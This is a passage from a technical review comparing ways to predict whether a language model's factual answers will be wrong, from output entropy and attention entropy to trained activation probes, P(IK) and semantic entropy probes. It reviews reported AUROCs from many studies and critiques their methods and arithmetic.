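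The line breaks probably made the softmax classifier less accurate too, whereas the activations at the same position can already contain information about the answer. Snyder and colleagues did not train a classifier on the distribution at the first content token, where Gabriel and Wang measure phi_first, so their comparison does not show whether activations outperform output probabilities taken at a better position.

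They also trained a classifier on all four signals together, but it did no better than the best single signals, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75 for the three larger models. They suggest that the combined classifier was harder to train because of its much larger input and mixed design. For Falcon-40B on TriviaQA, classifiers trained on early layers barely beat guessing, and performance rose through the later layers before levelling off.

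They used SelfCheckGPT as an outside baseline, which samples several responses and compares their text. With 20 samples, it scored between 0.43 and 0.58, far below the 0.79 that Gabriel and Wang found for semantic agreement. But the test was harsh, because most samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.1, where a model mostly repeats itself, and responses could run to 100 tokens, so much of the text had nothing to do with the answer.

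### The same probabilities reduced to their entropy

Before training any classifiers, Snyder and colleagues looked at the entropy of the same softmax distributions. Entropy was usually slightly higher before a wrong answer, but this difference was not consistent across models and question sets. It was about as small at later tokens of the response. The entropy of the attributions was lower for wrong answers on the three T-REx topics but slightly higher on TriviaQA.

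This finding is more directly relevant to first-token entropy than the AUROCs are. The softmax classifier always beat guessing, and it used the same probabilities from which entropy is calculated, so those probabilities must contain information about correctness that entropy discards. Snyder and colleagues gave no AUROC for entropy alone, so the amount of information lost is unknown.

Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens hold the probability. If a distribution has 90% on a line break and 10% on "Paris", moving the 10% to "I" leaves the entropy unchanged, although "I" might lead to "I don't know". A classifier given every token's probability can learn the difference. It can also learn that certain tokens appear with certain types of question, which may reflect the difficulty of the topic more than the model's knowledge of the specific fact.

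### Activation entropy

*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies entropy to the neurons inside the network. Its framework, HaluProbe, takes internal signals from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, and tests how well each signal separates factual output from hallucinations.

A feedforward block first multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, which gives one value per neuron. It then passes each value through a nonlinear function, here GELU. Wang and colleagues call the result the activation map:

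a = GELU(Wx + b)

They divide each neuron's value by the total, and take the entropy of the shares:

p(j) = a(j) / Σ a(k)

activation entropy = −Σ p(j) log p(j)

Suppose a layer had four neurons, with activations of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the activation entropy is 1.21 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39. Wang and colleagues suggest that low activation entropy may signal overconfidence and therefore hallucination, which is the opposite of how output entropy is usually interpreted.

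The formula can fail because GELU activations can be negative. GELU multiplies its input by the cumulative normal distribution at that input, so every negative input gives a negative output, down to about −0.17. If the fourth neuron's input were −1, its activation would be −0.16 and the shares would be 0.60, 0.30, 0.15 and −0.05. These sum to one, but they are not a probability distribution, and the logarithm of the last share is undefined. The total activation can also be negative. If one neuron had an activation of 1 and ten others had −0.16, the total would be −0.6, and the one active neuron would have a share of −1.67.

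Any program that computes this entropy must therefore change the values first. In the four-neuron case, setting negative values to zero gives an entropy of 0.96 nats, while dropping the minus signs gives 1.09. Wang and colleagues do not say which method they used.

Llama-2 uses SiLU, a similar function, instead of GELU, in a gated design that it shares with most current models. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) describe this design in *NeuroActiSep*. Each neuron computes two numbers from the input, applies SiLU to the first, and multiplies the result by the second. The second number can have either sign, so a neuron's output can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Negative values are a large part of the activity in such a model, and every way of removing them discards information.

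An earlier measure with a similar name avoids the problem. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, measured how the activation of one candidate answer spreads over the prompt. At each prompt position, they took the vector from a late layer, applied the model's output matrix and a softmax, and recorded the candidate's probability. A second softmax, across positions, turned these probabilities into positive shares that sum to one. For example, in the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the candidate "Apple" might have a high value at "Beats Music" and low values elsewhere, so the entropy of its shares would be low.

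Chen and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts that each come with a true and a false completion. With the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the true completions tended to have lower entropy, which distinguished them from the false ones with an AUROC of just over 0.75. Their measure is specific to a particular answer, whereas HaluProbe's describes a layer's overall activity.

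### HaluProbe's results and their errors

Wang and colleagues' two main datasets were HaluEval, which tests factual answers, and CNN/Daily Mail, which tests whether a summary stays true to a news article. They report accuracy instead of AUROC, so guessing scores 0.5 if right and wrong outputs are equally common.

| Signal | HaluEval, Llama-2 | HaluEval, Vicuna | Summaries, Llama-2 | Summaries, Vicuna |
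|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last layer | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Activation map | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Activation entropy | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Attention entropy | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The hidden state, which is the layer's full vector, outperforms activation entropy by about 0.2 throughout. But the activation map is also a full vector, with thousands of values, and it did slightly worse than its own entropy. That entropy can in principle be computed from the map, so the classifier evidently failed to make use of the larger input.

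In a separate test, they gave the classifier all the signals at once and varied which tokens it used. With the first token alone, accuracy was 0.50 to 0.53 across both models and datasets, about the same as guessing. The last token did little better, at 0.51 to 0.53, and combining all tokens by their average or maximum gave 0.51 to 0.52. The inputs included the hidden state, which reached at least 0.74 by itself in the other test. Something in this setup therefore hid a signal that was there, so the result is poor evidence about the first token in particular.

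HaluProbe's results also contradict its dataset table, which lists 7,632 factual and 2,368 hallucinated answers by Llama-2 on HaluEval. Activation entropy correctly classified 68% of factual and 41% of hallucinated answers, which would give an accuracy of 0.62 on that mix. The reported accuracy is 0.55, which matches an even mix, so the test set must have been roughly balanced. Calling every answer factual would be 76% accurate on the listed mix, the same as the hidden state's score, but only about 50% accurate on a balanced test set. The hidden state therefore did help distinguish factual from hallucinated answers.

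For the summaries, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. The dataset table shows an almost even split between hallucinated and factual summaries for Llama-2, but the reported accuracy for the product of token probabilities fits only if about three quarters were factual. Some of Vicuna's results are arithmetically impossible. The reported accuracy using its hidden state is 78% on summaries, with success rates of 79% on hallucinated summaries and 80% on factual ones. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of those two rates, so it can't be lower than both.

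Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. In the results table, all 60 numbers for Vicuna are identical to those for Llama-2 and differ from Vicuna's scores elsewhere in the paper, presumably because one model's results were copied over the other's. The Llama-2 numbers match the rest of the paper. For that model, the accuracy of the hidden-state classifier falls from 0.76 on HaluEval to 0.52 on summaries and 0.50 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

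HaluProbe is therefore weak support for any precise claim. It is still plausible that activation entropy is a poor predictor, because the newer *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that activation sparsity, another measure of how concentrated neural activity is, gave no consistent signal of correctness across its benchmarks.

### Neuron values without the entropy

Derogar Odolou and colleagues trained classifiers on the individual values of the same kind of neurons in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took these values at the last prompt token, before the model had generated anything. They used CounterFact to rank neurons by how much their average values differed between true and false answers. They then trained the classifiers on the top few thousand neurons, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and tested them on another 10,000.

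| Predictor on TriviaQA | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole answer | 0.617 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.625 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| P(True) | 0.730 | 0.745 | 0.720 |
| Last-layer vector, linear probe | 0.762 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| Last-layer vector, neural network | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.820 |
| Selected neurons, neural network | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.830 |

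These values are AUROCs. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were on average. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, was no better than the best output score for Qwen and Llama, but the small neural networks beat every output score for all three models. So part of the advantage usually credited to activations depends on the classifier and on having enough labelled questions to train it.

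On CounterFact, neurons drawn at random from the whole network did slightly better than those selected by ranking. For Mistral, for example, the random neurons had an average AUROC of 0.829, against 0.825 for the selected ones. Information about correctness must therefore be spread over many neurons. Selection did help with very small sets. On TriviaQA, a linear probe on 16 selected neurons beat one on the entire last-layer vector.

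That last result shows that a predictor doesn't need thousands of inputs, but it does need information that activation entropy discards, namely which value came from which neuron. Suppose one neuron tends to be active for names the model has learned facts about and another for names it hasn't. If their values are 3 and 1 for one question and 1 and 3 for the next, both questions have an activation entropy of 0.56 nats. A probe that subtracts the second value from the first gets +2 and −2, which separates the questions. Dividing each value by the total, as the entropy calculation does, also removes the overall strength of the activity, so values of 30 and 10 would give the same entropy.

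The entropy of the output distribution loses the same kind of detail, but it is more clearly related to correctness. When the likely tokens begin different answers, a wide spread of probability means that no answer is much more likely than the others. A wide spread of activity over neurons doesn't indicate this kind of uncertainty, because neurons are not alternatives to one another and a confident answer may involve many of them.

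### Attention entropy

Entropy is better suited to attention weights than to neuron values because the weights form a probability distribution. Each attention block contains several heads, and at every token position each head uses a softmax to assign weights to the current and earlier positions. Attention entropy is low when a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens and high when it spreads its weight evenly over many.

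Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a small graphics card. The study used 400 items from each of four datasets and averaged the entropy over all heads in each of the first, middle and last layers.

| Dataset | Evidence in the prompt | Attention entropy, best of three layers | Linear probe, best layer |
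|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | Yes | 0.866–0.941 | 0.997–0.998 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.489–0.603 | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER | No | 0.580–0.686 | 0.921–0.960 |
| Simple true and false statements | No | 0.639–0.774 | 0.998–1.000 |

The AUROCs are ranges across the three models. Attention entropy worked well only on HaluEval, where the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts, and the first layer was the best of the three layers there. Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the supporting words when the passage supports the answer. But at the first layer, the vectors contain little more than each token's identity and position, so low entropy there may only mean that the answer repeats a word from the passage. Answer length, which the study does not control for, could also play a part, because attention can spread over more positions in longer text.

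Aiersilan gave the model a finished answer from the benchmark and took all signals at that answer's last token, so none of these figures measure prediction before the answer. The near-perfect probes had access to the answer they were classifying and could learn any difference in style between true and false answers. Their AUROCs are therefore not comparable with those for first-token entropy.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, used answers the models generated themselves. For each head and token, they computed one minus the sum of the squared attention weights. This value is 0 when all the weight is on one position and 0.75 when four positions share it equally. It increases with Rényi entropy, a variant of entropy.

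They chose it because it also equals a measure of how easily further training could change the head's attention pattern. They propose that training settles the patterns behind well-learned facts, so a diffuse pattern may indicate a fact the model never learned properly. To check this, they tested a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on 1,000 TriviaQA questions at five stages of its training. Attention became more concentrated for the questions on which the model improved most. The effect was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

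The measure needs no training. Averaged over all heads, it had a mean AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, against 0.646 for token entropy. On closed-book TriviaQA the figures were 0.693 and 0.609. On HotpotQA, where the prompt contains supporting passages, the measure's average was only 0.668. So attention entropy can carry some signal without an evidence passage, at least when it is computed over every layer and many tokens. But four of the five models reasoned at length before answering. For Llama-3.1-8B, the only one that answered directly, token entropy was the best untrained score.

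Ostmeier and colleagues also provide the cleanest comparison between a vector and its average. They gave the heads' separate values to a logistic regression instead of averaging them. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, this raised the AUROC by 0.141 to 0.867, about the same as a hidden-state probe (0.868). When the questions came from different datasets, the gain disappeared. The untrained average scored 0.736, within 0.001 of the logistic regression and close to the hidden-state probe (0.739).

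*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far each head's attention is from a uniform distribution. For n positions, this distance is log n minus the attention entropy, so it contains nearly the same information as the entropy. The paper trains a logistic regression on the distances for individual heads and finds the signal spread over many heads and layers. The combination of heads the regression selects changes with the dataset and model family, which would explain why a trained probe transfers poorly.

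Attention entropy is of limited use as an early warning because a single token position cannot show how it changes during generation. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, right and wrong responses differed more in how much their attention entropy varied during generation than in its average. It fluctuated more in wrong responses and dropped more clearly near the end in right ones.

### Direct comparisons with output confidence

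The studies so far either compare activations with output scores taken at a poor position or leave out first-token entropy. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, directly compared a linear probe with the entropy of the first answer token, using 4,000 PopQA questions and three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The probe used the activation vector at the last prompt token, from a layer a little under halfway through the network.

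Each model answered every question six times, once greedily and five times by sampling, and could reply "I don't know". The target was whether at least one of the six answers was right. The probe's AUROC was 0.15 higher than entropy's for Llama and 0.11 higher for Gemma. For Qwen the two were nearly equal, at 0.877 and 0.879.

Much of the probe's lead probably comes from the refusals. The models declined to answer between 57% and 78% of the questions, and greedy refusals made up 68 to 92% of the cases with no right answer. A model that is certain to begin with "I don't know" has low first-token entropy, which a simple entropy score counts as a sign of a correct answer. A probe can learn to detect an upcoming refusal. In Gabriel and Wang's experiments, the models nearly always had to give a short answer, so refusals were less of a problem for the entropy score.

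Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether the probe and entropy could identify which wrong answers came from questions where at least one sample was right. The probe did better than entropy for Llama and Gemma, by 0.13 and 0.17, but not for Qwen. Even the better scores were weak, at 0.61 to 0.64, and there were only 33 to 71 such questions per model. Entropy was better at separating errors the model repeated in most samples from those it seldom repeated, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87, against 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. This fits the correlation between phi_first and semantic agreement.

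The strongest evidence that activations add information comes from Qwen, where the probe and entropy tied. Combining the two raised AUROC by 0.07 over entropy alone, so each must contain information that the other lacks. This is possible even though the output distribution depends entirely on the network's vectors, because the probe used only one vector from the middle of the network, and later layers still bring in information from other positions. A linear probe also can't compute entropy, which is not a weighted sum of the activations.

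Probes can lose their advantage over output confidence outside question answering. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares the two on programming problems. For DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model that fills in a program's tokens over several passes instead of strictly from left to right, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and the better of two confidence scores had 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, lower than the 0.703 for the log-probability of the completed program.

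Two studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on short factual questions from TriviaQA. In Gabriel and Wang's study, phi_first had an AUROC of 0.772 with no training. In the study by Derogar Odolou and colleagues, the neural network on the last-layer vector had 0.839 after training on nearly 10,000 marked answers. The difference of 0.07 is only a rough guide to the gap, because the prompts, questions and marking differed, and the model got 52% right in the first study and about 65% in the second. It happens to equal the average gap between activations and softmax probabilities in the study by Snyder and colleagues.

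A gain of that size would be useful on a fixed type of question, but it need not come from information about the answer in the model's activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), a correctness probe trained on Qwen3-1.7B was at most about three percentage points more accurate than a classifier given only features of the question, such as its wording and topic.

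## Probes that read only the question

At the last prompt token, a model has processed the question but has not started its answer. A probe that predicts at this point whether the answer will be correct may be detecting whether the model has already retrieved the fact, or only whether the question concerns an obscure subject, which a text classifier could detect without running the model. Kazei's small margin over question features suggests that the second possibility is a concern.

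### P(IK), the probability that "I know"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They added a value head, an extra output layer that turns the vector at the question's final token into a single number.

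To get training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". For an output p, the training loss on these copies is

−(20 log p + 10 log(1 − p))

which is lowest at p = 2/3, the share of right answers. The copies therefore act as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. A label based on one greedy answer would have been either 0 or 1, with no record of how often the model gets the question wrong.

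Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the rest of the network along with the value head, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe. The training may have strengthened a signal that was faint in the original activations.

On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.864 for picking out the questions the model answered correctly in more than half of its samples. Without further training, it also worked well on simple arithmetic (0.928), but less well on writing Python functions (0.687) and on filling in a missing word at the end of a story passage (0.606). Training on all four tasks raised the AUROC for story passages to 0.853, so the model could learn to predict its success there but hadn't learned to do so from trivia alone. Calibration transferred worse than ranking, as P(IK) was mostly too low on the new tasks and was low for almost all story passages.

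P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although training had included no such articles. A score based only on the subject's obscurity should not have risen this much, unless the presence of a relevant article was itself the cue.

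### A direction that separates right from wrong

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the models unchanged and used one of the simplest possible probes. They recorded the activation vector at the end of each question, let the model answer at temperature 0, and marked the answer. They then averaged the vectors for right answers and for wrong answers separately, and took the difference:

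w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

The vector w is what they call the in-advance correctness direction. To score a new question with activation vector h, they measure how far h lies along this direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with the vector (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly towards the right answers. The second number doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both averages.

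They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the best layer, and trained and tested the direction on the rest. They then applied it, without retraining, to questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a particular Olympic gold medal. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Layer used (total) | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals |
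|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 (32) | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 (80) | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 (28) | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 (64) | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 (32) | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 (36) | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 |

The direction transferred well to questions about cities and birth years and less well to those about medals, but it failed on GSM8K's maths word problems. The city and birth-year results address part of the concern about templates in PopQA. All the city questions have the same form, as do all the birth-year questions, so a score that only recognised the type of question would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each set.

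The score could still reflect how famous the person or place is. Mistral's highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. In one of its highest-scoring errors, it gave the birth year of A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, as 1892 instead of 1882. That score may be high because the model had learned a lot about Milne, though not this date.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that the probe performs robustly with as few as 160 training questions, and 2,560 were enough to match its performance with the full set of 48,540. The figure of 160 excludes the 10,000 marked questions they used to choose the layer. However, performance levelled off around the middle of the network in most models, so a developer could probably choose a reasonable layer with far fewer.

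The variety of the training questions matters too. Directions learned from the narrower sets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that each had picked up cues specific to its own set. But the directions learned from cities and birth years were more similar to each other and to the one learned from TriviaQA.

As with P(IK), ranking transferred better than any fixed threshold. For Ministral on city questions, the TriviaQA direction had an AUROC of 0.840, but with a threshold also chosen on TriviaQA, it classified only 50% of the questions correctly. A direction and threshold fitted to city questions classified 77% correctly. A system that withholds answers would therefore need some labelled examples of each new type of question to set its threshold, even if the direction transfers.

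### The link with "I don't know"

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. On average, these questions had the lowest scores, below even those the model answered incorrectly. The researchers conclude that the direction also captures confidence, and that a model gives this reply only when its confidence is very low.

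This makes the AUROCs harder to interpret. Anyone can recognise an "I don't know" without a probe, so the useful test is whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones when the model gives an answer. Refusals with very low scores raise the overall AUROC without improving that separation. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of probes with first-token entropy has the same problem. Recalculating the AUROCs without the refusals would show how much the refusals affect them.

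### What a question embedding can predict

To test whether the activations were necessary, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers that had no access to the model's internals. They used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each question into 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. They then trained a logistic regression and boosted decision trees on TriviaQA to predict from these numbers which questions each language model would answer correctly. They also asked the language models to state their confidence before answering. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

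| Predictor | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness direction | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Question embedding, logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Question embedding, decision trees | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

On TriviaQA, the embedding classifiers did better than the direction, by 0.03 with logistic regression and 0.09 with decision trees. So a probe's AUROC of 0.8 on such questions is not evidence that the model has special information about its own knowledge. The comparison also doesn't show that the activations contain less information than the embeddings, because the direction is a difference of two averages, which is a cruder classifier than the ones trained on the embeddings.

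On the other question sets, the order reversed. The direction beat the logistic regression by 0.16 on cities, 0.09 on birth years and 0.05 on medals. The decision trees had fitted TriviaQA best but transferred worst to these sets. For Qwen on medals, however, the logistic regression scored 0.622 and the direction 0.586.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's competence that the meaning of the question lacks. Their test supports a narrower claim, that the direction learned from trivia works better on new types of question than the embedding classifiers do. Those classifiers were not trained on any graded questions about cities. They may have learned which trivia topics are difficult, which would not help rank one city against another, even if the embedding does contain information about how well known each city is.

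### Knowledge or difficulty

Seo and colleagues estimated how much of such predictors' success comes from the question alone. They found strong question-based signals in many existing benchmarks. After they controlled for these signals, the model's own awareness contributed much less than earlier work had reported. Text alone can also match a probe early in generation. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a separate language model that read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response had an AUROC of 0.770, against 0.758 for a probe on the activations.

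To test for knowledge specific to one model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different mixtures of text. They selected the 650 TriviaQA questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B answered correctly.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

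Each model had a higher average P(IK) on the questions that it alone got right. The differences are small, at 0.055 and 0.068, but they go in opposite directions. If P(IK) measured only a question's general difficulty, both averages would be higher on the same set of questions.

However, a classifier's accuracy could come from the labels it was trained on rather than from the model's own internal state. If model A is bad at questions about sport, any classifier trained on A's results will learn to give those questions low scores. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained models A and B to predict each other's success as well as their own. Starting from the model being predicted helped in only one of the two comparisons. B predicted its own success better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but both predicted A's success equally well (0.863).

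Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions without supporting documents. They trained probes on each model's activations at the last token of the question to predict both that model's success and the other models' success. They also tried an embedding model, this time training and testing it on the same type of question.

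On the full test sets, classifiers using a model's own activations predicted its correctness only slightly better than classifiers using embeddings. For two of the three models, the model's own activations worked about as well as those of another language model. The embedding classifiers' poor results on cities and birth years may therefore be due more to poor transfer than to information missing from the embeddings.

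The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this agreement can hide self-knowledge. If Gemma's activations show that Gemma knows an answer, Llama probably knows it too, so a probe on Gemma's activations can predict Llama's success without using anything specific to Llama.

They therefore tested the same probes, without retraining, on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Here each model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, by about 5%. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with the model retrieving facts as it processes the question. All the probes had much lower AUROCs on these questions than on the full sets.

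This is the strongest evidence that activations contain more than general difficulty, but it overstates the practical benefit. When Gemma knows an answer that Llama doesn't, Gemma's knowledge misleads a probe that uses Gemma's activations to predict Llama's success. The test includes only questions where this can happen, about a fifth of the total. On an ordinary mix of questions, the model's own activations had little or no advantage.

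On mathematical problems, Ashuach and colleagues found no such advantage, even where the models disagreed. However, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that activations on such problems reflect a kind of difficulty different from what humans find hard.

### Predicting how much the answers would vary

A probe can also learn to predict how uncertain the model is, which doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* sampled ten answers to each training question and computed their semantic entropy. It then split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, using the threshold that kept the values within each group closest together. Finally, it trained a logistic regression to predict the group from a single activation vector, so the trained probe needs no sampling.

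The researchers tested probes at the last prompt token and at the last token of the finished answer. At the end of the answer, the probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and they did only slightly worse before the answer began. Some of this success came from the questions. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, probes on Llama-2-7B had very high AUROCs even in the early layers. Many BioASQ questions are yes-or-no questions, which leave few possible meanings for the answer, so a probe could do well by recognising that format.

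Most tests of whether these probes predict errors applied them at the end of the answer. In those tests, the probes performed about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions. On unfamiliar question sets, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher for short answers. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in the model's activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on outside facts. It is less certain whether the probes have the same advantage when applied before the answer.

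For short answers, phi_first is an obvious alternative to a semantic entropy probe, because it overlaps with semantic agreement and requires no training. The probe would be most likely to help where the first token depends mostly on wording. For full-sentence answers, the probes often worked best in the middle layers, which the researchers attribute to the last layers being devoted to predicting the next token.

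### Soft targets and attention over the prompt

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, used soft labels like those behind P(IK), but kept the language model fixed. They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and trained a probe to predict the share that were wrong. If four of the ten are wrong, the target is 0.4, even if the greedy answer is right. They prove that this share has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the model's true error rate on a question.

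Their probe also reads every prompt token instead of only the last. It learns a query vector q and uses it to give each token's activation vector h(j) a weight:

weight(j) = exp(q · h(j)) / Σ exp(q · h(k))

The probe then applies a logistic regression to the weighted average of the vectors. The weights can be large for a few informative tokens, such as a name, and close to zero for most of the prompt.

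The questions came with a paragraph containing the answer, so these experiments test reading comprehension more than recall. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five models with up to 9 billion parameters.

| Probe, before the answer | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average of all tokens | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention, right-or-wrong labels | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
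| Attention, soft targets | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Attention accounts for most of the improvement, and soft targets add 0.02 to 0.03. But the linear probe was a weak baseline because it used only the last layer and averaged over all prompt tokens, most of which belong to the paragraph. Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not test a probe on the last prompt token alone, the usual choice elsewhere, so the benefit of attending to the whole prompt is uncertain. On HotpotQA, the results with soft targets and with ordinary labels are identical to four digits for two of the five models. That is unlikely for separately trained probes and may be a copying error.

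Miftakhova and Zaytsev also trained soft-target probes on the tokens of the finished answer. This raised average AUROC by 0.04 on SQuAD, by less than 0.01 on Natural Questions and by 0.07 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. So for short answers drawn from a passage, most of what such a probe can detect is already present before the answer begins.

### Forecasting the activations of the answer

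In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) predict the answer's activations rather than a single score. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500,000 chat prompts four times each and averaged the activation vectors at one layer over all the tokens of each answer. They then trained a second network to predict this average from the prompt's activations.

Some versions of this network also predict how much the average will vary from one sampled answer to another. The best version's predictions had a rank correlation with the observed variation of 0.83 on new chat prompts, and of 0.61 and 0.68 on two unfamiliar sets of prompts. The aim is similar to that of semantic entropy probes, but the activations can also vary with wording and style, even when every answer means the same thing.

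He and Jiralerspong used the forecasts to predict behaviours such as deception and encouragement of self-harm, not factual errors. They trained classifiers on the activations of real answers and applied them to the forecasts. In all four groups of behaviours, this method, with the best network for forecasting average activations, was more accurate than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, though sometimes only slightly. Whether the forecasting step would help with factual questions is untested.

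Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the answers of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. Much of the information about the answer in a prompt's activations is therefore common to different models, as with the probes that Ashuach and colleagues tested on full question sets. This result is weaker evidence about factual knowledge, because an average over a whole answer probably reflects its topic and style more than whether a particular fact is right.

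### Comparisons with first-token entropy

Sadeghi and Becker still provide the most direct comparison on closed-book questions, although the many refusals make their results hard to interpret. Miftakhova and Zaytsev mostly compared their probes with entropy averaged over the whole answer. But they also tested MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), where answers are one token long and that average should equal first-token entropy.

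| Task | Model | Entropy of the answer | Linear probe before the answer | Attention probe before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| BoolQ | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| BoolQ | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| BoolQ | Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| BoolQ | Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

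On MMLU-Pro, entropy, which needs no training, beat the linear probe for both models, but the attention probe did slightly better than entropy for the larger model. For the smaller model, the attention probe's AUROC of exactly 0.50 suggests that its training failed.

On BoolQ, the attention probe won by a wide margin for three of the four models, but it may not have detected uncertainty. A model that says "yes" too often is right mainly when the true answer is yes. A probe could then predict success by predicting the true answer from the prompt's activations, while entropy could not separate right answers from wrong ones if the model always said "yes" with confidence. The entropy result for Llama-2-7B is also doubtful, because the paper gives exactly the same value for that model on a different task with long answers.

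The available figures for ordinary trivia come from separate studies with different prompts, questions and marking, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. On TriviaQA, the correctness direction's AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was within 0.01 of both phi_first and the first-token entropy in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell between the two. It was clearly ahead only for Mistral-7B, where it exceeded phi_first by 0.07.

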